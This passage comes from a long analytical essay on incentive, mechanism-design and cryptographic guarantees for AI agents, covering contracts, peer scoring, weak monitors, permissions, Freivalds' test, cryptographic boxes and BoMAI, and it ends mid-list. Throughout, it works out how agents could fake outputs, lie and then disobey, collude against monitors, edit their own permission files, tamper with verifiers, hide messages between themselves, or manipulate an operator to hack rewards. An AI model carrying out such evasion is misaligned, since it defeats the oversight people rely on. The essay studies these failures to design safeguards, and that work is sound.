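The guarantee is 25 when D is zero and falls to zero when D reaches 56.25. When D is 100, she could lose about 16 on average. So the theorem's conclusion that she should pay a share still holds when the agent can do damage, but hiring the agent is profitable in the worst case only if the maximum damage is fairly low.

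The guarantee has a similar limit when the agent can steal. The four steps depend on the assumption that no action has a negative cost, meaning the agent gets nothing from an action beyond its pay. Carroll relaxes this by allowing private benefits up to a known maximum. If Mina's agent might get a private benefit of 11, the best share for her to pay it rises to 60% and her guarantee drops to 16. If it might get 75, the entire surplus from the sales work, no contract guarantees her anything. Carroll says his model doesn't suit cases where the agent might steal all the output. An AI agent that could take control of its own reward would be one of those cases.

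A standard remedy is to sell the business to the agent. Mina would charge it 75 for the shop and let it keep everything the shop earned, so the agent would bear any damage itself. The agent must then be able to pay 75 even when the shop earns nothing, and limited liability rules that out. An AI agent could lose only what its developers had already given it and could take back.

A false reading breaks the guarantee without any sabotage or theft. Suppose the agent can make the sales system display 100 while selling nothing. It collects 50 and Mina loses 50, although under the theorem she should gain at least 25. Step 3 no longer holds because her half of the displayed sales isn't money she received. Changing the share α wouldn't help if the fake reading costs nothing to produce, because the agent would still get the same pay as for honest work and save the 25 that the work would have cost.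 This is the same problem as the sheet of paper in front of Cohen's camera. Mina's remedy is to check the stock and the bank account, which again raises the question of who does the checking.

### Asking the agent what it can do

Mina might try to learn what the agent can do by offering several contracts and seeing which one it picks. Carroll proves that this doesn't raise her worst-case guarantee. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the designer gains more from asking the agent, partly because she assigns probabilities to the different kinds of agent she might face instead of considering only the worst case.

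An agent's type is a complete description of the agent, including the actions it can carry out, its preferences, its beliefs about the world, and the quality of the information it will receive before it acts. The agent knows its own type, but the designer doesn't. An agent can hide abilities it has but can't fake ones it lacks.

The revelation principle makes the designer's problem manageable. It shows that a simple system, in which the agent reports its type and she recommends what to do, can achieve anything she could achieve in equilibrium with a more elaborate system of questions, tests and replies. She can build the elaborate system's equilibrium strategies into the simple one, which then works out what an agent of the reported type would have said and done. If the agent could gain by lying to the simple system, it could have gained by the same lie in the elaborate one, which equilibrium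 rules out.

Textbook versions often stop at honest reports, because the designer carries out the decision herself. An AI agent also acts after reporting, so it has to be both honest and obedient, and checking these separately isn't enough. Suppose an email agent may or may not be able to send messages as well as draft them. The designer pays 10 for drafting to an agent that says it can only draft. If an agent admits that it can send, she pays 12 for drafting and blocks the send function. Now take an agent that can send and would get 5 from sending something unauthorised:

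- If it is honest and obedient, it gets 12.
- If it lies about its ability and then only drafts, it gets 10.
- If it lies and then sends, it gets 10 + 5 = 15.

An agent gains nothing by lying alone, and an honest agent can't send, but an agent that lies and then disobeys does profit. Bergemann and colleagues therefore require that no combination of a false report and a later action be profitable. In this example, the designer can also block the send function for agents that claim they can't send, without hurting those that are telling the truth.

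The rewards in this framework can depend on the action itself, so the designer must be able to tell what the agent did. This assumes away the problem of the false sales reading. Carroll's employer, by contrast, sees only the output.

### Using one AI system to discipline another

Bergemann and colleagues then analyze three schemes in which a designer sets AI agents against one another. All three succeed when each agent acts alone. AISI lists collusion between AI agents, and between agents and the systems that monitor them, as an open problem, so each scheme is worth testing against agents that collude.

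Peer scoring relies on one agent's private information helping to predict another's. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it's true, two agents both see a high signal. If it's false, one of them, chosen at random, sees a low signal and the other sees a high one. The human wants both agents to take action 1 when the claim is true and action 0 when it's false, but each agent prefers action 1 either way.

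An agent that sees a low signal knows that the other's is high. An agent that sees a high signal thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other's is high too. The designer scores each report by how well the beliefs that go with it predict the other agent's report:

| | Other reports high | Other reports low |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports high | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports low | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, telling the truth scores 2/9 higher on average than lying, whichever signal an agent has seen. The designer multiplies the scores by a number large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain from lying. She also adjusts the reward to cancel the agent's preference for action 1, and prohibits every action except the one she recommends. The human then gets the right action every time.

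Suppose the two agents agree always to report high. Each scores 7/9 every time, compared with an average of 2/3 under honest reporting, and the human gets action 1 whether or not the claim is true. But an agent whose partner always reports high can score 1 by reporting low, so the agents need some way to bind themselves to the agreement. AISI notes that AI agents may be better at this than people, since they might show one another their code or reasoning. Bergemann and colleagues leave mechanisms that could deter collusion to future work.

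Their second scheme couples the agents' rewards. Two agents each choose a number, and the human wants both numbers to equal θ, which the agents can see. Agent 1 would like to choose θ + b and agent 2 would like θ − 3b. The human knows that agent 2's bias is three times agent 1's and in the opposite direction, but doesn't know b. If b is 1 and nobody intervenes, the agents miss by 1 and 3, and the human's loss, the sum of the squared errors, is 10.

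The designer fines both agents for disagreeing. One version charges agent 1 twice the square of the gap between their choices and agent 2 seven times that square. In the only equilibrium, agent 1 chooses θ + 0.2 and agent 2 chooses θ − 0.2, which cuts the human's loss to 0.08. The scheme works because the size of the gap depends on b, so the fines adjust to a bias that the human never observes. Heavier fines bring both choices closer to θ.

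Fines for disagreeing also give the agents a reason to agree on something other than θ. If both choose θ − 1, they pay no fines and each misses its own ideal by 2. Their combined payoff is −8, compared with −9.92 in the equilibrium, and the human's loss rises to 2. Agent 1 does worse than in the equilibrium, so it would agree to this only if agent 2 compensated it. The opposed biases therefore give the human some protection, as long as the agents can't pay each other or trade favours across tasks.

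### A weak monitor with a strong agent

The third scheme is the one with a weak AI monitor that can observe a stronger actor's bias, perhaps by reading the actor's written reasoning. The monitor has a bias of its own and, unlike the actor, can't see θ, which lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Bergemann and colleagues compare three levels of authority. The monitor might only approve the actor or replace it with a fixed default, it might choose which actions to permit, or it might set the actor's rewards. If the monitor's own bias is 0.1, their formulas give these expected squared errors for the human:

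| What the monitor controls | Unbiased actor | Actor with a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or rejection | 0 | 0.090 |
| The permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| The rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets the rewards can get the actor to do whatever the monitor wants, so the human replaces the actor's bias with the monitor's. This helps if the actor is badly biased but hurts if the actor was fine to begin with. Bergemann and colleagues cite Hurwicz here on who guards the guardians.

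Their menu of rewards for a biased monitor works because every reward on it leaves open two extreme actions, one far above the sensible range and one far below it. If the monitor picks a reward meant for a less biased actor, hoping to push the result upwards, the actor will sometimes jump to the high extreme. The monitor dislikes that far more than it likes the small shift it wanted, so the risk deters it from picking the wrong reward.

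That protection fails if the actor can promise not to jump. Suppose the actor's bias is 0.3, the monitor's is 0.1, and the monitor picks the reward meant for a bias of 0.2. If the actor stays within the sensible range, it will usually choose θ + 0.1, which is what the monitor wants. The actor gains too, because this reward penalizes it less for choosing high numbers. Both are better off whatever θ is, without any payment between them. The human's expected loss rises from zero to about 0.009, which is small only because the monitor's bias is small. The actor must keep its promise even when θ is above 0.9, where it would gain by jumping. But this pact requires less of the agents than the other two, because both agents prefer higher numbers, whereas the agents with coupled rewards wanted to go in opposite directions.

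### What the designer still has to hold fixed

Even without collusion, all three schemes need a designer who keeps her word. An agent that reveals its bias will get a reward that offsets the bias. But if the designer may later use this information to retrain the agent, revealing the bias could leave it worse off despite the reward. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer commits to the mechanism in advance, and they say that revising it in response to the agent's past actions needs a separate analysis. Their theorems therefore don't cover an agent that can persuade the designer to change the rules after it has reported.

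The rewards also have to stay out of the agent's reach. In peer scoring, Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards as free and unlimited, because turning up a number in a training process need not cost any money. The method relies on this assumption when the two signals lead to similar beliefs. In the example above, telling the truth has an advantage of 2/9. If the beliefs differed by only one percentage point, the advantage would be 0.0002, and the designer would have to scale up the scores more than a thousand times as much to give the same incentive. If an agent could break into the system that issues rewards, the amount it could take would grow by the same factor.

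Finally, the designer still needs to know every possible action, whereas Carroll's employer does not. A rule that prohibits everything outside the recommended set doesn't require a list of what it prohibits, but the designer still has to notice when the agent has done something else, and the more unfamiliar the action, the less likely she is to recognise it.

### Permissions that the agent cannot cross

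Besides offering rewards, developers withhold passwords, block network access and run agents in closed environments. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) models these restrictions by separating the actions an agent is capable of from the actions the mechanism authorises. At each date the agent chooses from the actions that are in both sets. If the email agent is capable of drafting, sending and deleting, and the designer authorises drafting and archiving, the agent can only draft.

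The framework extends the work of Bergemann and colleagues to ongoing relationships. An agent's abilities and preferences may change between periods, and its current conduct can affect its later permissions. The designer can therefore discipline an agent with the prospect of more or less autonomy, as well as with rewards. Monitoring also helps discipline the agent. Tian shows that better evidence never hurts a designer who is free to ignore some of it, but that she may do better by not disclosing all of it. What becomes public affects how she later treats the agent, and therefore what the agent wants to do now.

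Tian also allows for actions that the designer can't see. Rewards depend on a public outcome, and the designer's own payoff can depend on both the outcome and the hidden action. Tian's model can therefore describe Mina's false sales reading, which Carroll's can't. Faking is an action that produces a good public outcome but a bad result for Mina. She could look for other evidence that distinguishes faking from selling, or for permissions that make faking impossible, but she would first have to think of faking as something the agent might do.

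Tian's analysis also shows a limit of peer scoring. When reports can vary continuously, an agent may gain more from a very small lie than it loses in score. Suppose a lie of size ε gains the agent ε and lowers its score by 1,000ε². Any lie smaller than 0.001 is then profitable, and a lie of 0.0005 is the most profitable. Higher stakes on the score shrink the lie but never quite remove it. A human could tolerate an error of that size for most purposes, so this seems less serious than collusion.

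Limiting the agent's actions to those it is both capable of and authorised to take does not answer the objection from the true game. Suppose the email agent is also capable of editing the file that lists its permissions. The designer hasn't authorised this, so in the model the agent can't do it. In practice, that depends on whether the software prevents it. If the software doesn't, the agent can choose anything it is capable of, and the authorised set describes only the actions the designer hoped it would be limited to. Tian describes the controls as technologically enforceable and, like Bergemann and colleagues, has the designer commit to the mechanism at the start. An agent that can alter the controls or the commitment is playing a different game from the one Tian analyses.

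Permissions still help. Mina's contract has to make honest work more attractive than every alternative the agent can think of, but withholding a password can block an action without offering the agent anything. Permissions also give engineers something specific to test, such as whether the agent can write to the permissions file. The guarantee is then more a claim about computer security than about incentives.

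### Choosing what to delegate

Other recent work starts from uncertainty about the agent's aims. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), Fudenberg and Liang consider an AI system that is either completely aligned or completely misaligned, and a single decision about which patients to treat. Unlike Carroll's worker, who is at worst indifferent to his employer, this system may be working towards the wrong result. The setting also limits the harm to treating the wrong people. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned systems, repeated dealings and more general payoffs to later research. In a 2026 paper that Tian cites, Dworczak and Smolin study how to make decisions when the advice may come from a misaligned source.

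These papers allow for a hostile agent, but only as an adviser, which is a narrower role than Mina's shop manager has. An adviser can do harm only through the decisions it influences. This is an advantage if a human makes each decision and can ignore the advice, but it also gives the agent a strong reason to manipulate the human's judgement.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) suggests a way to choose which tasks to delegate to an AI system. Its proofs indicate that delegating every kind of problem requires near-perfect alignment. Delegating particular kinds of problem can make sense even if the system is moderately misaligned, provided it is sufficiently more accurate than the human or can do enough that the human can't. Unlike Carroll's guarantee, this judgement is about the average outcome to expect, so it requires estimates of how misaligned the system is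 and how much better it performs.

If ordinary work is worth 100 and costs 25, Mina could apply the same idea by giving the agent only jobs in which the worst possible damage is below 56.25 and doing the rest herself. She might let it write product descriptions but not give it access to the shop's bank account. She still wouldn't need a list of everything the agent could do, but she would need a reliable upper limit on the damage. If the agent can use its access to the product descriptions to get into the bank account, the worst possible damage is higher than she thinks.

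## Cryptographic proofs and the machines that run them

Mina's limit on the damage holds only if the agent can't get from the product descriptions into the bank account. Cryptographers specialise in proving what an attacker can't do. Some of their proofs hold regardless of the attacker's goals or computing power, so they seem to directly address the worry about agents that outthink their designers.

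### A check that cleverness doesn't beat

Suppose Mina's agent multiplies two large tables for her. Table A shows how many units of each product each customer ordered, and table B shows what each supplier charges for each product. The correct result, AB, shows what each customer's order would cost from each supplier. With 1,000 each of customers, products and suppliers, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, and Mina doesn't want to repeat them to check the agent's answer, C.

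The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a test that needs less computation. Mina tosses a coin for each supplier and keeps the suppliers whose coins land heads. For each product, she adds up the prices those suppliers charge. She multiplies A by this single list of totals and compares the result with the sum of the same suppliers' columns in C. If C is correct, the two always match. The test takes about a million multiplications and a few million additions.

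In a small example, one customer orders 1 unit of product A and 2 of product B, and a second customer orders 3 of A and 4 of B. One supplier charges 2 for A and 1 for B, and the other charges 1 for A and 3 for B. The first customer's order costs 4 from the first supplier and 7 from the second. The second customer's order costs 10 and 15, but the agent reports the 15 as 16.

| Suppliers chosen | Mina's totals | Totals from the agent's answer | Result |
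|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | match |
| First only | 4, 10 | 4, 10 | match |
| Second only | 7, 15 | 7, 16 | caught |
| Both | 11, 25 | 11, 26 | caught |

The test catches this error half the time, and it catches any false answer at least half the time. If C is wrong, at least one entry is off by a nonzero amount d. With the coin tosses for all the other suppliers fixed, including the supplier with the wrong entry changes the gap between Mina's total and the agent's by d, so the gap can't be zero both with and without that supplier. At least one result of that supplier's toss therefore exposes the error.

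Each test has at most a 1/2 chance of missing a false answer, so the chance that 20 independent tests all miss it is at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. The 20 tests take about 20 million multiplications instead of a billion.

A more intelligent agent has no advantage, because it has to send C before Mina tosses the coins and the argument covers every false C it could send. Repeated attempts help a little. An agent that submits a million false answers might have a 61% chance of getting at least one past 20 tests, but 40 tests would reduce that chance to less than one in a million.

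Freivalds' test works like a very simple interactive proof, with the agent as prover and Mina as verifier. Thaler's *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs* gives two requirements for such a system. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier. Soundness means that the verifier catches a lying prover with high probability, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Interactive proofs can also check much more than multiplication. *Notes for PAZK*, a summary of Thaler's textbook, includes the theorem that they exist for every problem a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem.

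### Security that rests on limited computing power

Most cryptography in everyday use offers a weaker guarantee. Thaler's textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) distinguishes interactive proofs from "arguments", in which convincing proofs of false statements may exist but finding one would take an exorbitant amount of computing power. Similarly, the key to most encryption can in principle be found, and security depends on nobody having a fast enough way to find it.

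Nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard. Cryptographers believe they are because many capable people have failed to solve them, but a more capable attacker may succeed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition. The model took about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't a specialist in the area. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

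The HAWK attack didn't endanger anyone's data, because HAWK isn't in use and its larger versions remain impractical to attack. The model also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. That attack works only on a version with 7 of the full 10 rounds, and even there it is far from practical. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls the two results very different in quality. Anthropic could run its HAWK attack from start to finish, whereas two of its researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the AES attack.

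Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, describes the results as early but worth watching. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), is fairly hopeful. He points out that the field is already replacing its older public-key schemes, so this is a good time to find weak candidates. Unless AI systems undermine all of the hard problems, he thinks the best outcome would be well-founded confidence in the ones that survive.

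The kind of guarantee a designer uses matters a great deal when the agent is an AI. A mathematical discovery could break a scheme that relies on a problem being hard, but it could not improve the agent's odds against Mina's 20 tests.

### What the proof takes for granted

Even the stronger guarantee is about an idealised Mina. It assumes that:

- She picks the suppliers at random. If the agent can predict which ones she'll leave out, it can put its errors in their columns.
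- Her computer runs the test as written. If the agent can replace the program with one that always reports a match, the arithmetic no longer matters.
- The coin tosses stay private until the agent has sent its answer. Seeing them early is as useful to the agent as predicting them.
- A correct product is what she needs. If the agent invented half the orders in table A, it can multiply the tables perfectly and pass every test.

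The first assumption has failed in practice even for a cipher with a proof of perfect secrecy. A one-time pad hides a message against any amount of computing power if the key is random and the sender uses it only once. In the 1940s Soviet printers duplicated some pages of key, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

Better engineering can secure the other assumptions, but not the last one. A designer can buy a better source of randomness or lock down a computer, but no machine can check a property that nobody has managed to write down. A proof system could show that Mina's agent added up its sales records correctly, but not that the sales were real.

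### Putting leakage into the model

The third assumption has a long history. *On Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (2012) explains that cryptographers often model an algorithm as a black box, with keys, internal computations and randomness that outsiders can't see. But real devices take time, use power and give off radiation. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret keys from several well-known systems by measuring how long their computations took. The proofs for those systems were correct, but they covered only attackers who saw messages and couldn't time the computations.

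Micali and Reyzin wrote in *Physically Observable Cryptography* that such attacks "successfully break mathematically impregnable systems" and threaten the relevance of the whole theory. They therefore added physical observation to the mathematical model. A designer states what the attacker may observe besides the messages, then proves security again for an attacker who can observe it.

Mina's test shows how this works. Suppose that the agent learns k bits of information about her coin tosses before it answers, and that this lets it pass t tests with probability q. An agent without the leak could simply guess those k bits. It would guess right with probability 1/2ᵏ and then do just as well, so it would pass with a probability of at least q/2ᵏ. But Freivalds' argument limits any agent without a leak to 1/2ᵗ. Therefore

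q ≤ 2ᵏ/2ᵗ.

If 10 bits leak and Mina runs 20 tests, the probability that a false answer gets through is at most 1 in 1,024. Ten more tests restore the odds that 20 tests give without a leak. The new proof covers leaks by radio, by timing or by some undiscovered effect, because it assumes a limit only on how much the agent learns. Carroll's contracts have a similar advantage with unknown actions. But Mina needs a reliable value for k, the number of leaked bits. If the agent can read every toss, k grows as fast as t, the number of tests, and extra tests don't reduce the risk.

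*Cryptography Against Continual Memory Leakage* (Kalai and Chen, 2011) describes two of the main choices in modelling leaks. Micali and Reyzin assumed that "only computation leaks", so data in storage stays safe until the device uses it. Akavia, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan later assumed that anything in memory could leak. A model can also limit leakage over a system's whole lifetime or let it continue indefinitely.

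*Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket* presents public-key schemes that stay secure even when a device continually leaks information about its secret key. Even a slow leak would eventually reveal the whole of a fixed key, so the device keeps replacing its key with a new, equivalent one, while the public key stays the same. An attacker may learn something about each version, but can't combine the fragments into a working key as long as the leak between replacements is small enough.

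### Whether the models catch up with attackers

In theory, this is real progress. Early models assumed an attacker could learn only a limited number of particular bits of the key. Later ones allow the attacker to learn almost any information about the device's memory, repeatedly, so their proofs cover more attackers. *A Survey of Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (Kalai and Reyzin, 2019) still claims only that researchers have built schemes that provably defend against "some" side-channel attacks.

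Engineers have to determine whether a particular device satisfies the assumptions. Common defences reduce how much a device leaks, but Standaert, Pereira and Yu (2013) warn that they usually slow the device down and depend heavily on assumptions about the technology that may not hold in practice. Researchers also disagree about how well the mathematical models describe real leaks. Chips don't come with a certified limit on leakage, such as 10 bits an hour, and a new way of analysing the same emissions can raise the estimate of how much a chip leaks.

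Extra protection can also introduce ordinary mistakes. *Attacking a Leakage-Resilient Authenticated Encryption Scheme Without Leakage* (Abed, Berti and Lucks) shows that the first published authenticated encryption scheme claimed to resist leakage was insecure even against an attacker with no side channel.

So the theory seems to be converging, in that each generation of models needs weaker assumptions than the last. Deployed systems still trail attackers, because someone has to measure how much a device leaks and can only use the methods known at the time. This is tolerable when attackers are about as capable as defenders, who can repair a device after learning of a new attack. It is less tolerable if the attacker is an AI system that finds the new method first and has a reason to hide it. Anthropic's experience also suggests that flaws turn up in code before they turn up in the mathematics.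 Before its HAWK result, the same model had found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, although the underlying algorithms were sound.

Better models of leakage also don't cover an agent that can alter the machine. Reading Mina's coin tosses is leakage, but replacing her program is tampering, and a proof of security against one doesn't guarantee security against the other.

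### Running an auction without trusting the auctioneer

An incentive mechanism has the same difficulty as a cryptographic protocol when it is implemented on real devices. In the second-price theorem, the auction is a function from sealed bids to a winner and a price, but in a real auction somebody has to open the bids. Suppose the auctioneer sees Carla's bid of 100 and Dev's bid of 80, and invents a bid of 99. Carla still wins but pays 99 instead of 80. If she expects this, bidding her true value is no longer her best strategy, because a lower bid leaves the auctioneer less room to cheat.

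Opening every bid in public would prevent this fraud, but it would also reveal that Carla was willing to pay 100. The seller of the next painting could then set a minimum price of 99. Expecting this, Carla might again bid less than 100. The theorem leaves out both the possibility of fraud when bids are opened privately and Carla's reason to underbid when they are opened publicly.

Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali (2011), in *Perfect implementation*, look for a way to run a mechanism without adding anything of this kind. They start with a mechanism in "normal form", in which each participant makes one choice and the choices together determine the outcome. A perfect implementation is a concrete procedure that preserves all of the mechanism's strategic properties exactly, without using a trusted go-between or revealing private information. They prove that every normal-form mechanism has one.

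Their construction uses the same equipment as a fair lottery or a secret ballot. Participants put their information into envelopes, and a device shuffles the envelopes so that nobody can tell which is which. A mediator handles the envelopes. Izmalkov and colleagues call him "verifiable" because he performs only prescribed actions, in public, so anyone watching can see that he is following the instructions. He also never learns anything that should stay private. An auctioneer in this position never sees Carla's bid, so he can't use it against her.

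This is the closest the theory comes to eliminating the gap between a designed game and the one people actually play. But the theorem relies on physical assumptions that are reasonable for people in a room with paper envelopes: the envelopes hide their contents and look alike, nobody can open one unnoticed or follow it through the shuffle, and everyone can see what the mediator does.

AI agents would presumably need electronic envelopes. Encryption could provide these, but most practical encryption is secure only if the agents' computing power is limited. Tamper-resistant hardware could replace encryption, but then the designer has to worry about side channels again. Electronic protocols also tend to involve long exchanges of random-looking numbers, in which two agents could hide messages to each other. This would let them coordinate in a way the original mechanism didn't offer, which a perfect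 implementation must avoid.

Even perfect envelopes preserve a mechanism's weaknesses along with its strengths. Carla can still pay Dev to bid zero.

### Cryptographic boxes for AI

The same tools could confine an AI system instead of checking its answers. In 2010 Paul Christiano, who later became a leading alignment researcher, proposed this in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. He wanted to run a program that might be extremely dangerous, get something useful out of it and give it no other influence on the world. Like Bostrom, he worried that radiation from a running computer could escape an ordinary sealed room.

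Christiano's solution relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer carry out any calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result comes out encrypted too. His procedure has four steps:

1. The developers encrypt the AI's program and run it in encrypted form, far away from the secret key.
2. The AI writes its answer, which is also encrypted.
3. The developers destroy the AI and run an automatic test on the encrypted answer, then decrypt a single bit that shows whether it passed.
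4. If it passed, they decrypt or run the approved answer. Otherwise they do nothing.

The security of the first step follows from the security of the encryption. If running the encrypted AI had a detectable effect that running an encrypted harmless program didn't have, anyone could use that effect to tell the two encryptions apart. If the encryption is secure, nobody can do this efficiently, so the running AI has no such effect that anyone could efficiently detect.

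Christiano notes that computations using the secret key may leak it through a side channel, as radiation, and that a sufficiently capable AI might recover it from detailed sensor data. He suggests that using quantum computers or splitting up the key might prevent this.

The filter also has to let an answer through. If a problem has one correct answer, like Mina's multiplication, an AI that wants its answer to pass has no choice about what to send. If 1,000 business plans would pass the test, the AI can pick the one that suits it best, which gives it about 10 bits of influence. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a follow-up from the same year, Christiano compares this to talking through a filter with a genie who wants to destroy civilisation.

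### Whether the test can recognise a safe answer

Christiano's most ambitious use for the box was to have the AI design a second AI that was provably friendly to humans. One critic commented on the post that this was very unlikely to help. The proof methods the critic had in mind would preserve trusted programmers' good intentions while an AI modified itself. Verifying a finished AI from a hostile designer would need much stronger methods, and people who had those could probably build a friendly AI themselves.

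Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a machine might find a proof that humans could check but not find themselves. But he accepted that somebody would first have to define friendliness in formal language, and that this might be as hard as the original problem. He thought the test was the scheme's weak point, and that the quarantine would work as long as his assumptions about computing held.

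Another commenter suggested having the AI write a textbook from which people could learn to build a friendly AI themselves. Christiano said he would be very afraid to open such a channel. Freivalds' test can catch a wrong matrix product in a textbook, but readers could miss a persuasive error.

Supporters of more recent work on "guaranteed safe" AI hope to supply the missing test. They want a formal definition of safety, a mathematical model of the world and a proof that the AI system's behaviour meets that definition within the model. This would be valuable for a narrow job with clear rules, such as keeping a machine's temperature below some limit. For Mina's agent, the model would have to cover customers, banks and everything the agent might persuade people to do.

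Cryptography also limits less formal tests. Under standard assumptions, some AI models can't be protected by any efficient filter that distinguishes every harmful request from harmless ones. A safety filter therefore can't in general have the kind of guarantee that Freivalds' test has. This is a worst-case result, so filters may still be useful in practice.

### The cost of a box

*FHE can't save us*, a critique first posted in 2024, accepts the theory behind Christiano's box but objects to the amount of computation it would need. It estimates that fully homomorphic encryption increases the computation required by a factor of between 1,000 and a million, and reports that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds. At the low end of that range, a 100-day training run would take about 270 years on the same hardware. Very optimistic assumptions about special chips reduce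 the factor to between 10 and 100, but a company in a competitive market would still have little reason to accept such a slowdown. The critique adds that whoever held the decryption key to a powerful AI would have a dangerous amount of power.

In July 2026, *A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposed multiparty computation as a cheaper alternative. It splits the program between at least three computers, so that no single one has any information about what it is running. Suppose the program has to add two secret numbers, 7 and 5. The user draws one random line that starts at a height of 7 and another that starts at 5, and gives each computer one point from each line:

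| | Start (secret) | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First line | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Second line | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

Each computer adds its own two numbers. The sums lie on a new line, and any two of them are enough to find its start at 12. One point alone doesn't reveal where a line starts. (The real protocol uses a finite number system, in which a single point reveals nothing about the start.) Multiplication is harder because multiplying two lines gives a curve, and the computers have to exchange messages to get back to a line. With addition and multiplication, they can run any program.

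This security doesn't depend on a problem being hard to solve, so a mathematical discovery can't break it. The numbers on any one computer look just as random for a dangerous program as for a harmless one, so anything that computer physically does is equally likely with either program.

However, the guarantee holds only if the computers follow the protocol and keep their numbers private. Because signals might leak between them, the proposal recommends putting them at least a kilometre apart in shielded, secure buildings, but it says even this may not be enough. In a demonstration with a simple grid-based program called the Game of Life, the protected version ran only three times slower. But the demonstration kept all three computers' shares on one machine, so it didn't include the delay of sending messages over a distance. Even light needs about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, and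 a modern processor can do thousands of operations in that time. The proposal reduces the number of messages by grouping operations, but a long chain of dependent steps would still be slow.

Terrisse, who works on cryptographic boxes, wouldn't approve of building a superintelligence in one, even if the builders never intended to decrypt a single bit. He thinks a box is better than no box, but that running such a system at all is too dangerous.

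Christiano has also lost enthusiasm for the idea. Commenting on *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption*, he says he wrote the 2010 post before he had really got into AI safety, and mostly because the idea of using encryption to protect people from data amused him. He thinks even a tenfold increase in cost would probably be too much, and that effort is better spent on cheaper, more ordinary protection against side channels. He also doubts that escapes by radiation are an important part of the problem. He expects companies to give AI systems wide access to the world or to the companies' internal work, where they could cause plenty of trouble well before a boxed system could do anything transformative.

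## Agents given no reason to act outside the game

Christiano designed his encrypted box to hold an AI system that would try to get out. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a system that would gain nothing by getting out. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter later argued that advanced agents will tamper with their own rewards, but that argument does not apply to BoMAI, which seeks only near-term rewards, because it assumes an agent that seeks rewards far in the future.

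### One room and one episode

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator replies to each message and scores it from 0 to 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of rounds, and the agent acts to maximise its total score for the current episode. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining round scores zero.

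The agent can affect the outside world only through what Mina does after she leaves. By then it has received every score that counts toward its objective, so controlling the outside world can't raise any of those scores.

Suppose an episode has ten rounds and honest work earns an average of 0.8 per round. The agent could instead spend two rounds persuading Mina to install a program once she gets out, and score nothing in those rounds. The program has a 90% chance of giving the agent full marks in each of the next 1,000 episodes. If it fails, the developers shut the agent down.

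| | This episode | Next 1,000 episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 8 | 8,000 | 8,008 |
| Persuading Mina | 6.4 | 9,000 | 9,006.4 |

A far-sighted agent compares the totals and persuades Mina, while a myopic agent compares 8 with 6.4 and does the work. Making the program more reliable, or having it last a million episodes, wouldn't change the myopic agent's choice. So the developers don't need to detect or punish the plot, whereas the auctioneer had to detect and punish Carla's bribe.

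Even a fairly short-sighted agent can still prefer the plot. Suppose there is no limit on the number of later episodes, and the agent values each one at a fraction γ of the one before. It prefers the plot once γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 1.6, which happens when γ is above about 0.62. If the persuasion made the agent lose only 0.1 in the current episode instead of 1.6, a γ of just over 0.09 would be enough.

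Even when γ is zero, the agent is only indifferent to the outside world. If it could carry out the plot without losing any score, plotting and not plotting would tie, and BoMAI's rules break ties arbitrarily. An elaborate plot seems unlikely to arise by chance, but the objective does not penalize one.

### What the agent has to learn

The argument so far assumes that the agent understands its situation. But BoMAI has to learn about the world from experience, and what it learns could be wrong.

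Mina's scores end up in the computer's memory, which creates the same problem as Cohen's camera. The agent might conclude that its score is the number she types, or whatever the memory eventually contains. Both theories fit its experience as long as nobody has altered the memory. Under the second theory, the agent has a reason to trick Mina into starting an outside process that later changes the stored scores for this episode.

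Cohen and colleagues try to solve this through the agent's prior, which is the probabilities it gives to different theories before it has any evidence. Each theory is a computer program that predicts the agent's observations and scores. A program can use unlimited memory between episodes but only limited memory during one. A program for the first theory can wait until the episode is over to update its model of the outside world. A program for the second has to produce the scores during the episode, so it must simulate what Mina will do outside while its memory is limited.

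The prior multiplies a program's probability by a factor β below 1 for every extra bit of memory it needs during an episode. If β is 0.1, a program that needs three more bits starts out 1,000 times less likely. If two programs predict the agent's experience equally well, the evidence never changes that ratio.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Cohen and colleagues call a theory "benign" if, according to it, the agent's actions in an episode can't affect that episode's scores by way of the outside world. Their theorem is that the probability of the agent eventually using only benign theories approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof has three steps:

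1. The agent's favoured theory eventually predicts its experience very accurately.
2. Any theory that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true theory does. This is an assumption.
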